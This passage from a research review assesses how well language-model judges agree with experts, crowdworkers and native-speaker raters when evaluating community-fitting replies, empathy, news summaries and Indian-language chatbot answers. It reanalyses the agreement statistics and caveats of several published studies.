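The win rates are only as reliable as the models that did the judging, so Gerard and Volkova checked those models against their panels of three experts on 200 examples. The experts agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46. The rank correlation between the experts' combined judgements and the models' combined judgements was 0.51, and the models matched the majority of the experts in 78.4% of cases. Gerard and Volkova conclude that the models' combined judgement is no less reliable than an additional human annotator.

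Comparing 0.51 with 0.46 favours the models, because alpha measures agreement between individual experts, while the correlation uses an average of three experts, which is easier to match. We can roughly correct for this by treating alpha as the correlation between two experts and using the averaging formula from the previous section to estimate the correlation between a fourth expert and the average of the other three.

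| Community | Alpha among experts | Fourth expert with the average (rough) | Models with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Eating disorders, forums | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Conflict, VK | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| All four | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

By this estimate, the models do slightly worse than a fourth expert in every community. With 200 examples, the 95% confidence interval around 0.51 runs from about 0.40 to 0.61, so the difference is too small to be sure of. The comparison is also between a single expert and nine pooled verdicts from three models, so one call to one model would probably do worse.

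The models look better when measured by how often they match the expert majority. If each comparison has two possible outcomes and the experts choose each equally often, an alpha of 0.46 means that two experts agree on 73% of examples. A fourth expert would then match the majority of the other three on between 73% of examples, if disagreements cluster on a few hard ones, and 79%, if they are spread evenly. The models' 78.4% is near the top of that range.

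That result depends on the two outcomes being equally common, and Gerard and Volkova don't report how common each was. The experts compared a model's reply with a real one from the community. If they preferred the real reply 80% of the time, a judge that always chose it would agree with individual experts 80% of the time and with the majority on most examples, even if it understood nothing about the community. Also, with 50 examples per community, each percentage should be a multiple of 2, but the figures for the eating disorder communities are 77.9%, 74.6% and 79.1%, so they must have been calculated from a different count.

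A more serious problem is that the experts and the model judges may have done different tasks. Gerard and Volkova describe a method in which the model judges compare a model's reply with a real one, as the experts did. But according to the caption of their win-rate table, the judges compared two models' replies, with real replies as context. The second task is harder. A judge can often tell a real forum post from a machine's imitation by its typos or bluntness, but this helps little in choosing between two imitations. A judge's success in comparisons with real replies is therefore weak evidence that it can reliably compare density-guided training with plain fine-tuning.

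The criterion may also favour the new method. Density-guided training pushes replies towards what the community typically accepts, and a model judge that rates "authenticity" with real replies for comparison may reward replies for being typical. Experts might care more about whether the reply would help. The new method's lead over plain fine-tuning is so small that a slight bias in the judges' errors could produce it.

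Expert win rates would resolve much of this. Gerard and Volkova write in their abstract that human annotators and domain experts preferred their method's replies, but they publish no table of win rates. The 200 examples would be enough to confirm a lead as large as the one over the base model, but not the lead over plain fine-tuning, since detecting a true win rate of 55% with reasonable confidence takes nearly 800 comparisons.

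Gerard and Volkova warn that the method reproduces whatever a community's active members accept, including misinformation and exclusion, and that a coordinated group could steer it by flooding a forum with votes. They recommend it only for stable communities with established norms and enough text, and want anyone using it in a mental health forum to consult members first.

### Can a model recognise what a community values?

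Gerard and Volkova's judges had to recognise a fitting reply without having belonged to the community. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ability on 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Models had to classify each comment as high-scoring (in the top 5% for its subreddit) or low-scoring (below the 70th percentile), with half the comments in each group. The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. Guessing would give 0.5.

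The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62 when it was also given a description of the subreddit and the comment being answered. Small text classifiers trained separately on each subreddit averaged 0.74. With plain prompts, the language models rejected over 80% of the comments that communities had valued most, often because they missed an inside reference, casual humour or plain personal experience, which a daily reader of the forum would recognise as signs of a regular. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help.

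The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the prompted models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, all well behind today's strongest. Scores also depend on timing and luck, so no judge could reach 1. Still, one of Gerard and Volkova's three judges, GPT-5-nano, is smaller than the GPT-5-mini that Goyal and colleagues found close to guessing. Gerard and Volkova's judges had an easier task in one respect, because they could see real replies from the community.

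*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) shows the same difficulty more sharply. Lin and Wei gave 17 models a profile of a subreddit, a post and about four replies, and asked which reply the community preferred. GPT-4o was right 38.6% of the time and the best model, DeepSeek-V3, 40.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing. In another task, the models wrote replies in a community's style, and GPT-4o, Grok-4-Fast and Gemini-2.5-Flash decided by majority vote which reply was more consistent with the community.

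GPT-4o was thus helping to judge which imitation fitted a community best, although it usually cannot pick the community's favourite from four real replies. It was also one of the models being judged. DeepSeek-R1 was the clear winner, although it had picked the community's preferred reply only 31.5% of the time. It may be good at imitating a community's replies but bad at choosing between them, or it may write in a way that other language models rate highly. Only people who know the communities could tell which explanation is right, and Lin and Wei did not use human judges for that task.

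### Asking people instead

Some researchers use automatic measures instead of judges. *RedditPersona* (2026) adapts models to communities using 16 million Reddit comments, and one of its measures is whether a classifier can identify the community a generated reply imitates. A model can pass that test by copying a forum's usual topics and vocabulary, even if its replies break the forum's norms.

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) did use human judges, but recruited them from Prolific, a site for paid online studies. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on votes from r/SuicideWatch, a peer-support forum for people in crisis. In two rounds, 210 crowdworkers rated the model's replies alongside real comments from the forum and replies by GPT-5-nano. The researchers added ratings from the first round to the training data for the second.

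In the second round, the crowdworkers gave the real comments an average of 1.94 out of 5 for building a connection with the person in distress. GPT-5-nano averaged 3.97 and the trained model 4.06. For avoiding harmful or judgemental suggestions, the real comments averaged 2.95, GPT-5-nano 4.59 and the trained model 4.49. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that forum members are far worse at supporting each other than a small chatbot is.

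The trained model's replies may be better than the forum's own. Strangers often write clumsy replies to people in crisis, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes may reflect what feels good to bystanders. But the crowdworkers rated general qualities such as empathy and readability, and nobody asked them whether a reply belonged in r/SuicideWatch. The model's replies averaged 331 words and were much more formal than those on the forum. Someone who has posted there for years might find more comfort in a short, rough comment from a person who has been through the same thing.

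The real comments' scores were also unstable. Their average for connection fell from 2.69 in the first round to 1.94 in the second, while GPT-5-nano's barely changed. The two rounds used different posts, so some of the change may come from which comments were shown.

In a separate test, crowdworkers preferred an AI revision of a member's comment to the original in 83.7% of 424 comparisons. They rated the revisions only about 2.7 out of 5 for keeping the member's voice, so comments on a forum that adopted such a tool might become kinder but start to sound alike.

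Experts can judge both how closely a model resembles a community and how harmful its output is, and a closer resemblance may mean more harm. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, trained models on tweets from six communities concerned with diet and body image, one of which promoted eating disorders. Two eating disorder experts found that the harmful messages in the trained models' tweets resembled the community's own more closely than those of a model that had only seen examples in its prompt. This closer fit is useful for studying and detecting risky communities, as Chu and colleagues intended, but it would also be a reason to keep such a model away from anyone with an eating disorder.

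In the University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, members of the community judged a community-trained model without knowing it. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that this model, which was trained on comments that had won deltas, earned a delta for 9% of its comments, compared with about 3% for human comments. But general-purpose models with no community training earned one for 17% of theirs.

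So training on the community's own successes may have made the model less persuasive. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, though, at 5% to 14% and 12% to 23%. The comparison is also imperfect because the general-purpose replies came from three different models, while the community-trained ones all came from GPT-4o. In every condition, members saw only the reply that a model judge had chosen from 16 drafts. A delta also records that a comment changed one reader's mind, which it can do even if it sounds nothing like the forum.

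These figures come from a preliminary write-up, and The Decoder reports that the team has since decided not to publish the results. The researchers could have asked members openly for their judgements. One of the forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that the moderators are happy to help researchers, especially those who explain their plans in advance.

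## Experts, crowdworkers and models rating the same texts

Gerard and Volkova compared model judges with experts but not with crowdworkers, while Kim and colleagues used crowdworkers but no experts. When experts, crowdworkers and models all rate the same texts, any differences between the groups must come from the judges or from how the researchers ran the ratings. In most such comparisons, models agree with experts more than crowdworkers do. Whether this means the crowdworkers are wrong depends on the kind of norm.

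### Three panels judging empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used 200 text conversations in which one side describes a personal problem and the other tries to help. They took 50 from each of four collections, one of which consists of replies from mental health subreddits. Each collection has its own rating scheme, and the four schemes contain 21 questions in total, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. Three communication scholars, who also co-wrote the study, rated the conversations independently, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Crowdworkers' ratings for three collections came from earlier studies, and the team recruited crowdworkers to rate the fourth.

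The team calculated weighted kappa, with squared penalties, for each question. The median across the 21 questions was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating. Between the crowdworkers' average and the experts' median it was 0.33. (The discussion in the paper gives 0.20 for this last figure, but the values published for each question have a median of 0.33.)

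Gemini seems as reliable as an expert, but it had the easier task of matching the experts' median. If we treat kappa as a correlation and the median as an average, a fourth expert would reach about 0.68 on that task. Claude and GPT-4o did worse than Gemini in a supplementary table, with medians of 0.52 and 0.40 compared with Gemini's 0.53, though the table's figures for Gemini differ somewhat from those in the main text. All three models are now well behind the best available.

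Gemini tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of kappas. Agreement among experts predicted crowdworkers' agreement with them much less well, with a correlation of 0.17. Both estimates are imprecise because there were only 21 questions. The rough 95% confidence intervals are 0.34 to 0.85 for Gemini and −0.28 to 0.56 for crowdworkers.

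### Visible behaviour and inferred understanding

Some of the questions were much easier to agree on than others.

| What the question asks about | Two experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical support, such as advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Trying to explore the other person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Communicating an understanding of those experiences and feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
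| Dismissing the other person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed most about behaviour that is visible in the text, such as a piece of advice or a question about someone's feelings. But to decide whether a reply communicates understanding, a rater has to infer what the writer grasped and how the recipient would take it. Someone who writes "that sounds so hard" may have understood the problem completely or may write the same thing to everybody.

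On understanding, Gemini agreed with the experts' median rating at 0.59, twice the experts' agreement with one another. Two of the experts agreed with each other at 0.62, but the third agreed with each of them at below 0.30. The median and Gemini's ratings both mostly follow the two who agreed, so Gemini's higher figure doesn't mean that it judges understanding better than the experts do.

Dismissing emotions is a worrying exception. The experts agreed moderately well about it, but Gemini hardly agreed with them, and no model in the supplementary table has a kappa above 0.14. If dismissive replies were rare in the sample, a few misses would be enough to produce such a low kappa. Still, this is one of the faults a support forum would most want a judge to catch, and a median over 21 questions doesn't show how low the agreement on it is.

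*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found a similar contrast in political science. The three authors, all doctoral students, classified texts in 14 yes-or-no tasks based on published studies. They agreed well on whether a text contained negative campaigning (an alpha of 0.87) or dealt with taxes (0.75), but no better than chance on whether its rhetoric was emotive (−0.02).

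Clearer instructions can greatly increase agreement. On one task about an adversary's domestic politics, agreement among the students was about 0.27. They rewrote the instructions with sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement rose to 0.64 when they reclassified the same texts. Some of that gain may come from having written the new rules and seen the texts before. But several recent models, which had neither advantage, reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students under the new instructions. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

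Community rules also vary in how much they leave to the judge. Different judges should be able to apply "Don't recommend a dose" consistently, because they can see whether a text recommends one. "Be supportive" requires far more interpretation, so low agreement on it may be due more to the rule than to the judges.

### What each panel was told

All three panels in the empathy study answered the same questions, but the models got guidance that the crowdworkers did not. The models' prompt included several pages on empathic communication, based on the team's own reading of the research. It advised, for example, validating feelings before solving problems and asking permission before giving advice. It also included three sample conversations with expert scores. Part of the models' advantage over the crowdworkers may therefore be that they had been told what the experts were looking for.

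The crowdworkers' preparation also varied between collections. Those who rated the subreddit replies had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 ratings. The median kappa between crowdworkers and experts was 0.51 for that collection, compared with between 0.19 and 0.35 for the other three. On whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, the trained crowdworkers' median was 0.70, the same as the experts' and higher than Gemini's (0.64). Kumar and colleagues conclude that training does not close the gap between crowdworkers and experts, but their figures show only that the gap remained on some questions. The collections also differ in their conversations and questions, so we can't tell how much the training contributed to the higher agreement.

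Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Weighted kappa counts this gap as disagreement, and the published figures do not separate it from differences in how the two panels ranked the conversations.

Some of the differences go beyond how generously people rated. In one conversation, the supporter responded to a complaint by saying that everyone wishes things were different. The experts called this dismissive because it turned one person's trouble into something that happens to everybody. One crowdworker agreed with them, but another thought the response validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged them to say more, and a fourth thought it showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations from that collection that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts split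 in that way, but up to 11 crowdworkers rated each conversation, so they had more chances to disagree.

Nakamura and colleagues gave 165 crowdworkers the same written instructions as the doctoral students and the 13 models. Each crowdworker classified 20 texts from one task, ten on which the models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least. The crowdworkers still agreed with the students less than the models did, so unequal instructions are unlikely to fully explain the crowdworkers' lower agreement. However, the students had written the instructions themselves and presumably cared more about the result than the paid crowdworkers did.

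Models have not always agreed with experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had GPT-4 compare pairs of chatbot replies to 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared the same pairs. GPT-4 matched the dietitians' overall preferences 64% of the time and the psychologists' 60%, while the experts agreed with each other 75% and 72% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with lay users more often than with either profession. With only 25 questions per field, the difference between GPT-4's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other is about three questions.

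The written explanations are more revealing than the percentages. One psychologist objected strongly to a reply that gave a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed this kind of harm. It also treated longer, more detailed replies as clearer, whereas the experts worried that too much detail would overwhelm a client. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its overall agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field, but its agreement with the psychologists on which reply was clearer fell from 70% to 40%.

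GPT-4 is very old by now, and newer models may have a weaker preference for detail. Telling GPT-4 to play an expert did little, while the models in the empathy study, which were given detailed guidance and scored examples, did well. A community that wants a model judge to apply its standard should probably write the standard down and include examples, rather than just tell the model to act as a moderator.

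### Two reliable panels with almost nothing in common

News summaries are a useful control case because they have little to do with community norms, and two panels can disagree about them even when nobody's culture or membership is at stake. Narayanan compared model judges with a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers that had rated the same 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Averaged over these four qualities, the largest judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

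One crowdworker's ratings correlated about 0.62 with the average of the other four, which suggests that carelessness does not explain the crowdworkers' low agreement with the experts and the AI judge. A weak judge does not explain it either. Narayanan tested six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the largest model did.

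Differences between the 16 summarisation systems explain far more of the variance in the experts' average ratings than in the crowdworkers'. Every system summarised the same 100 articles, so Narayanan also calculated how much of the variance the article explains. If one system's summaries all scored 4 and another's all scored 2, the system would explain all the variance in their scores. The article would explain all of it if scores depended only on which article was summarised. The ranges below cover the four qualities.

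| Source of the ratings | Variance between systems | Variance between articles |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18% to 34% | 5% to 23% |
| Crowdworkers | about 1% | 11% to 16% |
| Largest model | 32% to 45% | 13% to 18% |
| Expected from random shuffling | about 1% | about 6% |

The model's ratings differed between systems, as the experts' did, but the crowdworkers' ratings depended on the article being summarized. Perhaps the crowdworkers liked summaries of interesting stories, or found some subjects easier to follow.

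Even so, the article explains only a small part of what the crowdworkers agreed about. Their average ratings were highly reliable, yet systems and articles together account for less than a fifth of the variance. So most of their shared view must be about individual summaries, and it is almost unrelated to the experts' view of the same summaries. Narayanan ruled out summary length as an explanation. The crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities, but not much more than the experts did, and their overall impression didn't match the experts' either.

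A clerical error would produce much the same results. If crowd ratings were attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other and their ratings would still depend on the article, but any difference between systems would disappear. There is no direct evidence of such an error. But Narayanan checked the data mainly by reproducing published figures for agreement within each panel, and such an error would leave those figures unchanged.

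The two panels also worked under different conditions. The experts rated the summaries twice and could see each other's first scores before the second round. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores, and had an alpha of 0.49, so they agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did in the first round. We can't tell whether the panels differ because of expertise, the second round or something else about how the ratings were collected. Narayanan warns against treating the result as evidence of poor crowd work, and notes that the crowdworkers had passed a screening and earned an average of $12 an hour.

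Newer models follow the same general pattern, except on fluency. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on summaries from the same collection. The models' alpha with the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance. For fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, which is worse than chance. The crowdworkers' alpha with the experts on fluency was also negative, at −0.39.

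The prompt may partly explain why the models disagreed with the experts. It asked for text without formatting problems, and every summary in the collection is in lower case, so the models may have marked summaries down for a fault that the experts ignored. The information needed to match the experts was available inside the models, because a simple classifier that Haldar and colleagues trained on the models' internal activity predicted the experts' fluency ratings with an alpha of up to 0.58 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. A model judge's disagreement with people can therefore come from one phrase in its instructions, which is much easier to fix than the model.

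### A model that agrees with the crowd

A model can also agree well with crowdworkers. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots leave people in control of their decisions, learning and relationships. The main judge, OpenAI's o3, starts each response at 10 points and deducts points for listed faults. For example, a chatbot loses 7 points if it gives the complete answer to a student who asked only for guidance.

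To check o3's ratings, the team had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 responses, with an average of 5.2 ratings per response. The crowdworkers got materials as similar as possible to the model's. Agreement (alpha) was 0.583 between o3 and the average human score, compared with 0.320 between one crowdworker and the average of the others.

This comparison is much fairer than most because both figures use an average of several people. The average used for o3 includes one more person, but correcting for that only lowers its figure to about 0.56, so o3's ratings still matched the crowdworkers' shared view better than a typical crowdworker's did. The crowdworkers disagreed so much that, by a rough estimate, even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.75.

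Models therefore don't always agree more with experts than with crowdworkers. On the news summaries, the best model's ratings had almost no correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings, but here the model agreed with the crowdworkers more than they agreed with each other. One likely reason is that the model and the crowdworkers here both had a detailed list of faults to look for, although the tasks also differ in many other ways.

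Sturgeon and colleagues do not treat crowdworkers' ratings as ground truth. When they reviewed cases where people and the model disagreed, they tended to side with the model, and they suggest that crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time. But they had also written the list of faults, so they would naturally favour a judge that applied it strictly. They had no panel of outside experts and recommend that future studies recruit some, such as professional teachers to judge whether a response encourages learning.

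Agreement on how to apply a list also doesn't show that people accept the norms behind it. One part of the test penalises a chatbot for agreeing to be someone's friend, partner or therapist. The team acknowledges that some people see nothing wrong with such relationships. A crowdworker who shares that view could still deduct points as instructed, and so agree closely with o3 while rejecting the rule.

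### When are the crowdworkers wrong?

According to *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (Northwestern University, 2026), models judge empathy almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts. Calling the models better assumes that the experts' ratings are correct, which is reasonable when the norm is a professional standard. If a dietitian says that a reply misstates the risks of a diet, or a psychologist objects that it diagnoses someone from two symptoms, a crowdworker who saw no problem with the reply is mistaken. A model that agrees with the professionals on such questions is the better judge, as long as the professionals largely agree among themselves.

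The assumption fails when ratings are meant to capture how ordinary people react. One of the four collections in the empathy study contains replies to people who had described a difficult situation of their own. Raters estimated how far each reply would make that person feel understood, validated or cared for. The people themselves had already reported how they felt, and their reports are surely the best reference available. Neither panel agreed well with those reports, but the crowdworkers came closer, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11 for the experts.

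Kumar and colleagues suggest that the people seeking support and the crowdworkers may both have inflated their ratings out of politeness. That could explain part of the gap, because the experts' stricter ratings overall lower their weighted kappa. Politeness alone can't explain the crowdworkers' kappa of 0.33, since two sets of high but otherwise unrelated ratings would have a kappa of about 0. The crowdworkers must have picked up something about which replies made people feel better.

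Lay reactions can also match the expert standard. In a later study by the same group, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), participants reliably recognised replies that met the researchers' criteria as expressing more empathy. People may be able to tell a better reply from a worse one even if they can't score each on a technical scale.

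A study of emotional support shows why it helps to ask both kinds of question. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people venting or seeking advice, once as a friend, once as a therapist and once with no assigned role. Two raters with clinical training, 94 crowdworkers and two models checked the replies for several behaviours, including endorsement, which means agreeing with the poster's view of what caused the problem or who was in the wrong. Endorsement is easy to miss because a reply can support a mistaken view in a warm, measured tone.

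For endorsement, the models' weighted kappas with the average of the two trained raters were 0.63 and 0.65. A majority of crowdworkers noticed only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. The trained raters are a shaky reference, though, because they agreed with each other at only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The researchers had also used one model's endorsement scores to choose replies with a wide range of scores, which tends to raise agreement.

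The crowdworkers also rated the replies for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, giving the friend's replies an average of 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. The difference was negligible, although the models had found more endorsement in the friend's replies. If the trained raters are right, the crowdworkers overlooked something in the text, but they weren't wrong to find the replies helpful. To detect endorsement and also learn whether people want to read the replies, a developer would have to measure both endorsement and helpfulness.

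A reply that endorses the poster's view is not necessarily a bad one. Chi and colleagues point out that agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be appropriate, and they did not measure how the replies affected anyone's state of mind. On r/vent, one of the subreddits they used, members may expect replies to take the poster's side, and a reply that gently questions the poster's account could seem rude. A counsellor can say whether a reply endorses the poster's view and why that might be risky, but only people who use r/vent can say whether it would be welcome there. The study recruited its crowdworkers from Prolific rather than from the subreddit.

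## Benchmarks built with communities and rated by their members

Many studies use crowdworkers, partly because recruiting people from a community takes time. Three linked projects in India instead paid native speakers of Indian languages to rate chatbot answers, mostly to questions that native speakers had also written. Model judges scored the same answers, so the projects show how well a model can replace raters whose languages and circumstances are scarce in its training text.

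The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a partner in two of the projects, gives an example of the problem in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. A woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want to send him to jail, and asks what she can do to be safe. The chatbot answers in English, citing the law under which she can complain to a protection officer or a magistrate. The law exists and the advice is usable, so a judge who checked only the legal facts would pass the answer, but it doesn't address her dilemma. According to CIP, a better answer might offer a confidential helpline in her own language, or explain that a protection order is different from sending him to jail.

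### Health organisations set the criteria and native speakers did the scoring

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) describe the first version of Samiksha, a test of chatbot answers to everyday health questions. They first interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. The organisations shaped the topics and criteria but did not score any answers because, though willing to help, they had too little time to apply a detailed rubric.

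One organisation favoured reassuring answers, even slightly optimistic ones, while another wanted complete facts with references. The organisations also reported that community health workers preferred short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer, more comforting ones.

The researchers reduced this advice to four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The organisations had also wanted chatbots to ask for missing details, reassure people without prescribing, and take family circumstances into account. None of these became a separate criterion, partly because the test allowed only one question and one answer. The four criteria could apply to almost any chatbot, so any local standard had to come from the raters.

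Karya, an Indian company that pays people for language work, recruited 15 native speakers to write 810 questions, split equally between Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One writer asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue. Another, who had given birth by Caesarean six years earlier and was hearing from everyone that it was time for a second child, asked whether a normal delivery was possible. The researchers' sample questions somewhat influenced what the writers asked. For example, after seeing one about snakebite, they wrote several about rat bites.

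Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Sarvam-M, which an Indian company built for Indian languages, answered every question. Then 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on each criterion. They also compared the answers in pairs by personal preference and recorded spoken reasons for their choices. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M served as model judges and did the same two tasks.

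### The models agreed with each other more than with people

Both model judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks. The native speakers gave lower and much more varied marks, often penalising missing information, small factual errors and awkward language that the models missed. Across individual answers, each model's scores correlated only about 0.13 with the native speakers' scores, while the two models' scores correlated about 0.40 with each other.

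Noise in the human ratings could explain part of the low correlation. The released data amount to one human score per answer for each criterion, with no record of who gave it, so nobody can calculate how well the raters agreed. But noise could be the main cause only if they disagreed a great deal. Even if two raters' scores correlated at only 0.20, correcting for that noise would raise the models' correlation from 0.13 to just 0.29.

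The models' lenient scoring could be another cause, since the scores don't show which answers are better when almost all of them get full marks. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because the judge has to choose. In these comparisons, the native speakers ranked Qwen3 first overall, while GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first, and they disagreed most in Kannada. Every judge ranked Llama last. A developer could therefore have relied on GPT-4o to reject the weakest of the three models, but not to pick the one the native speakers preferred.

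Sarvam-M, acting as a judge, preferred Qwen3's answers to its own, so a bias toward its own style doesn't explain the results. Mukherjee and colleagues later checked a larger group of judges on the same answers and found no sign that they favoured their own model family.

### The same raters can rank a model last or second

*Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) expanded the test to 23,785 questions in 11 languages, covering health, law, finance and education, with advice from 14 organisations. Raters in the first version had found accuracy hard to judge, so the new version asked raters whether they would trust the answer without checking it. It also added a question about how well the answer reflected their local context.

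Native speakers rated 14 models. GPT-5 came last in the standalone ratings but second in the pairwise comparisons, so a model judge that reproduced one ranking perfectly would still disagree with the other. The standalone form asked raters to tick faults such as repetition, bad word choice and poor flow, and Bhat and colleagues describe GPT-5's answers as wordy and full of jargon. Raters may have noticed those faults when asked about them and still preferred the answer to a less substantial one from another model. The standalone scores were also close, with only 0.25 points between the best and worst models on a scale from 1 to 3.

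The question about local context revealed errors that outsiders could easily miss. When someone asked in Bengali about paying an electricity bill online, one answer recommended payment services used in Bangladesh. Bengali is spoken in both India and Bangladesh, and the prompt didn't say where the person lived, so the model had to guess or ask. A rater in India would spot the mistake at once. The model judges saw only the question and answer, and Bhat and colleagues accept that such judges can't be expected to assess cultural relevance properly.

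These raters were not experts in law or medicine. CIP reports that the partners took a representative sample of ratings back to specialists and that the two groups' judgements of quality were consistent, but it gives no figure for the agreement.

### An earlier test with three raters per answer

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, allows the comparison missing from the health test. Three native speakers, recruited through Karya, judged every answer, so the researchers could measure how well people agreed with each other. The study covered 30 models and ten Indian languages, with about 90,000 human judgements. GPT-4 was the model judge.

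Each language had 20 questions: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Kannada question was why film actors don't become prominent in Karnataka's politics the way they do in neighbouring states. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa that works with more than two judges.

| Questions | Pairwise: people | Pairwise: people and GPT-4 | Standalone: people | Standalone: people and GPT-4 |
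|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 came close to the human level in pairwise comparisons but was well below it in standalone ratings, especially on cultural questions. The true gaps are probably wider, because the researchers compared GPT-4 with the human raters' combined verdict, which is easier to match than one person's. There were also only ten cultural questions per language, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect on the results.

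The pairwise results are in some doubt. When Mukherjee and colleagues examined the released data, GPT-4 agreed with each of the three people less often than chance would predict, with kappas of about −0.19. The people agreed with each other at about 0.54, which matches the published figure. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels for the two answers in GPT-4's data, so the published 0.49 may well be correct. But this can't be confirmed from the released labels, and Mukherjee and colleagues left these comparisons out of their analysis.

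GPT-4 was better at ranking whole systems than at scoring single answers. Watts and colleagues compared its rankings with human rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Tau averaged 0.76 for rankings based on comparing pairs of answers and 0.65 for rankings based on ratings, where it ranged from 0.43 in Bengali to 0.91 in Telugu. GPT-4 also placed itself 1.4 positions higher on average than people did.

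GPT-4 was also more likely than people to pick a winner when people had marked both answers as containing invented information (87% of the time, compared with 53%).

### Three kinds of agreement on the same answers

Two model judges may agree because they both recognise a good answer or because they both overlook the same faults, and the agreement figure would be the same in either case. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore report agreement between two models, between a model and a person, and between two people. Each comparison is between two individual judges, so averaging across judges doesn't raise any of the figures.

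Their study used 42 model judges, including 15 existing models and 27 versions that the researchers had trained or prompted differently. For the three-way comparison, they had five models score the 1,182 Pariksha answers, in eight languages, that all three people had rated. The last column below divides the model–person correlation by the geometric mean of the other two correlations, the same correction that Wong and colleagues used for panels in different cities.

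| Quality rated | Two models | Model and person | Two people | Model and person, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.83 |

Linguistic acceptability means whether an answer is grammatical and sounds natural to a native speaker. Two models agreed on it as well as two people did, at about 0.36. If the models and people were all judging the same thing with some random error, a model and a person should also have agreed at about that level. They agreed at only 0.207, so the models must share a standard for natural language that differs from the native speakers' standard.

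The corrected figure estimates how closely the models' shared view matches the native speakers' shared view once individual noise is removed. At 0.58 the two overlap, but a model could agree perfectly with the other models and still often be wrong about what sounds natural to native speakers. The match is closer for hallucinations (claims the model made up) and closest for task quality (whether the answer does what the question asked).

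Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that models' judgements come closer to people's when a quality can be verified. They may be right, but they class only task quality as objective, and one quality is little evidence. Whether a claim is invented is also a matter of fact, yet raters in the Pariksha study had to search online to check for hallucinations, and some found the concept tricky. Agreement may therefore depend on how easily a rater can see the answer, as it did in the study of empathy, where experts agreed most on visible behaviour.

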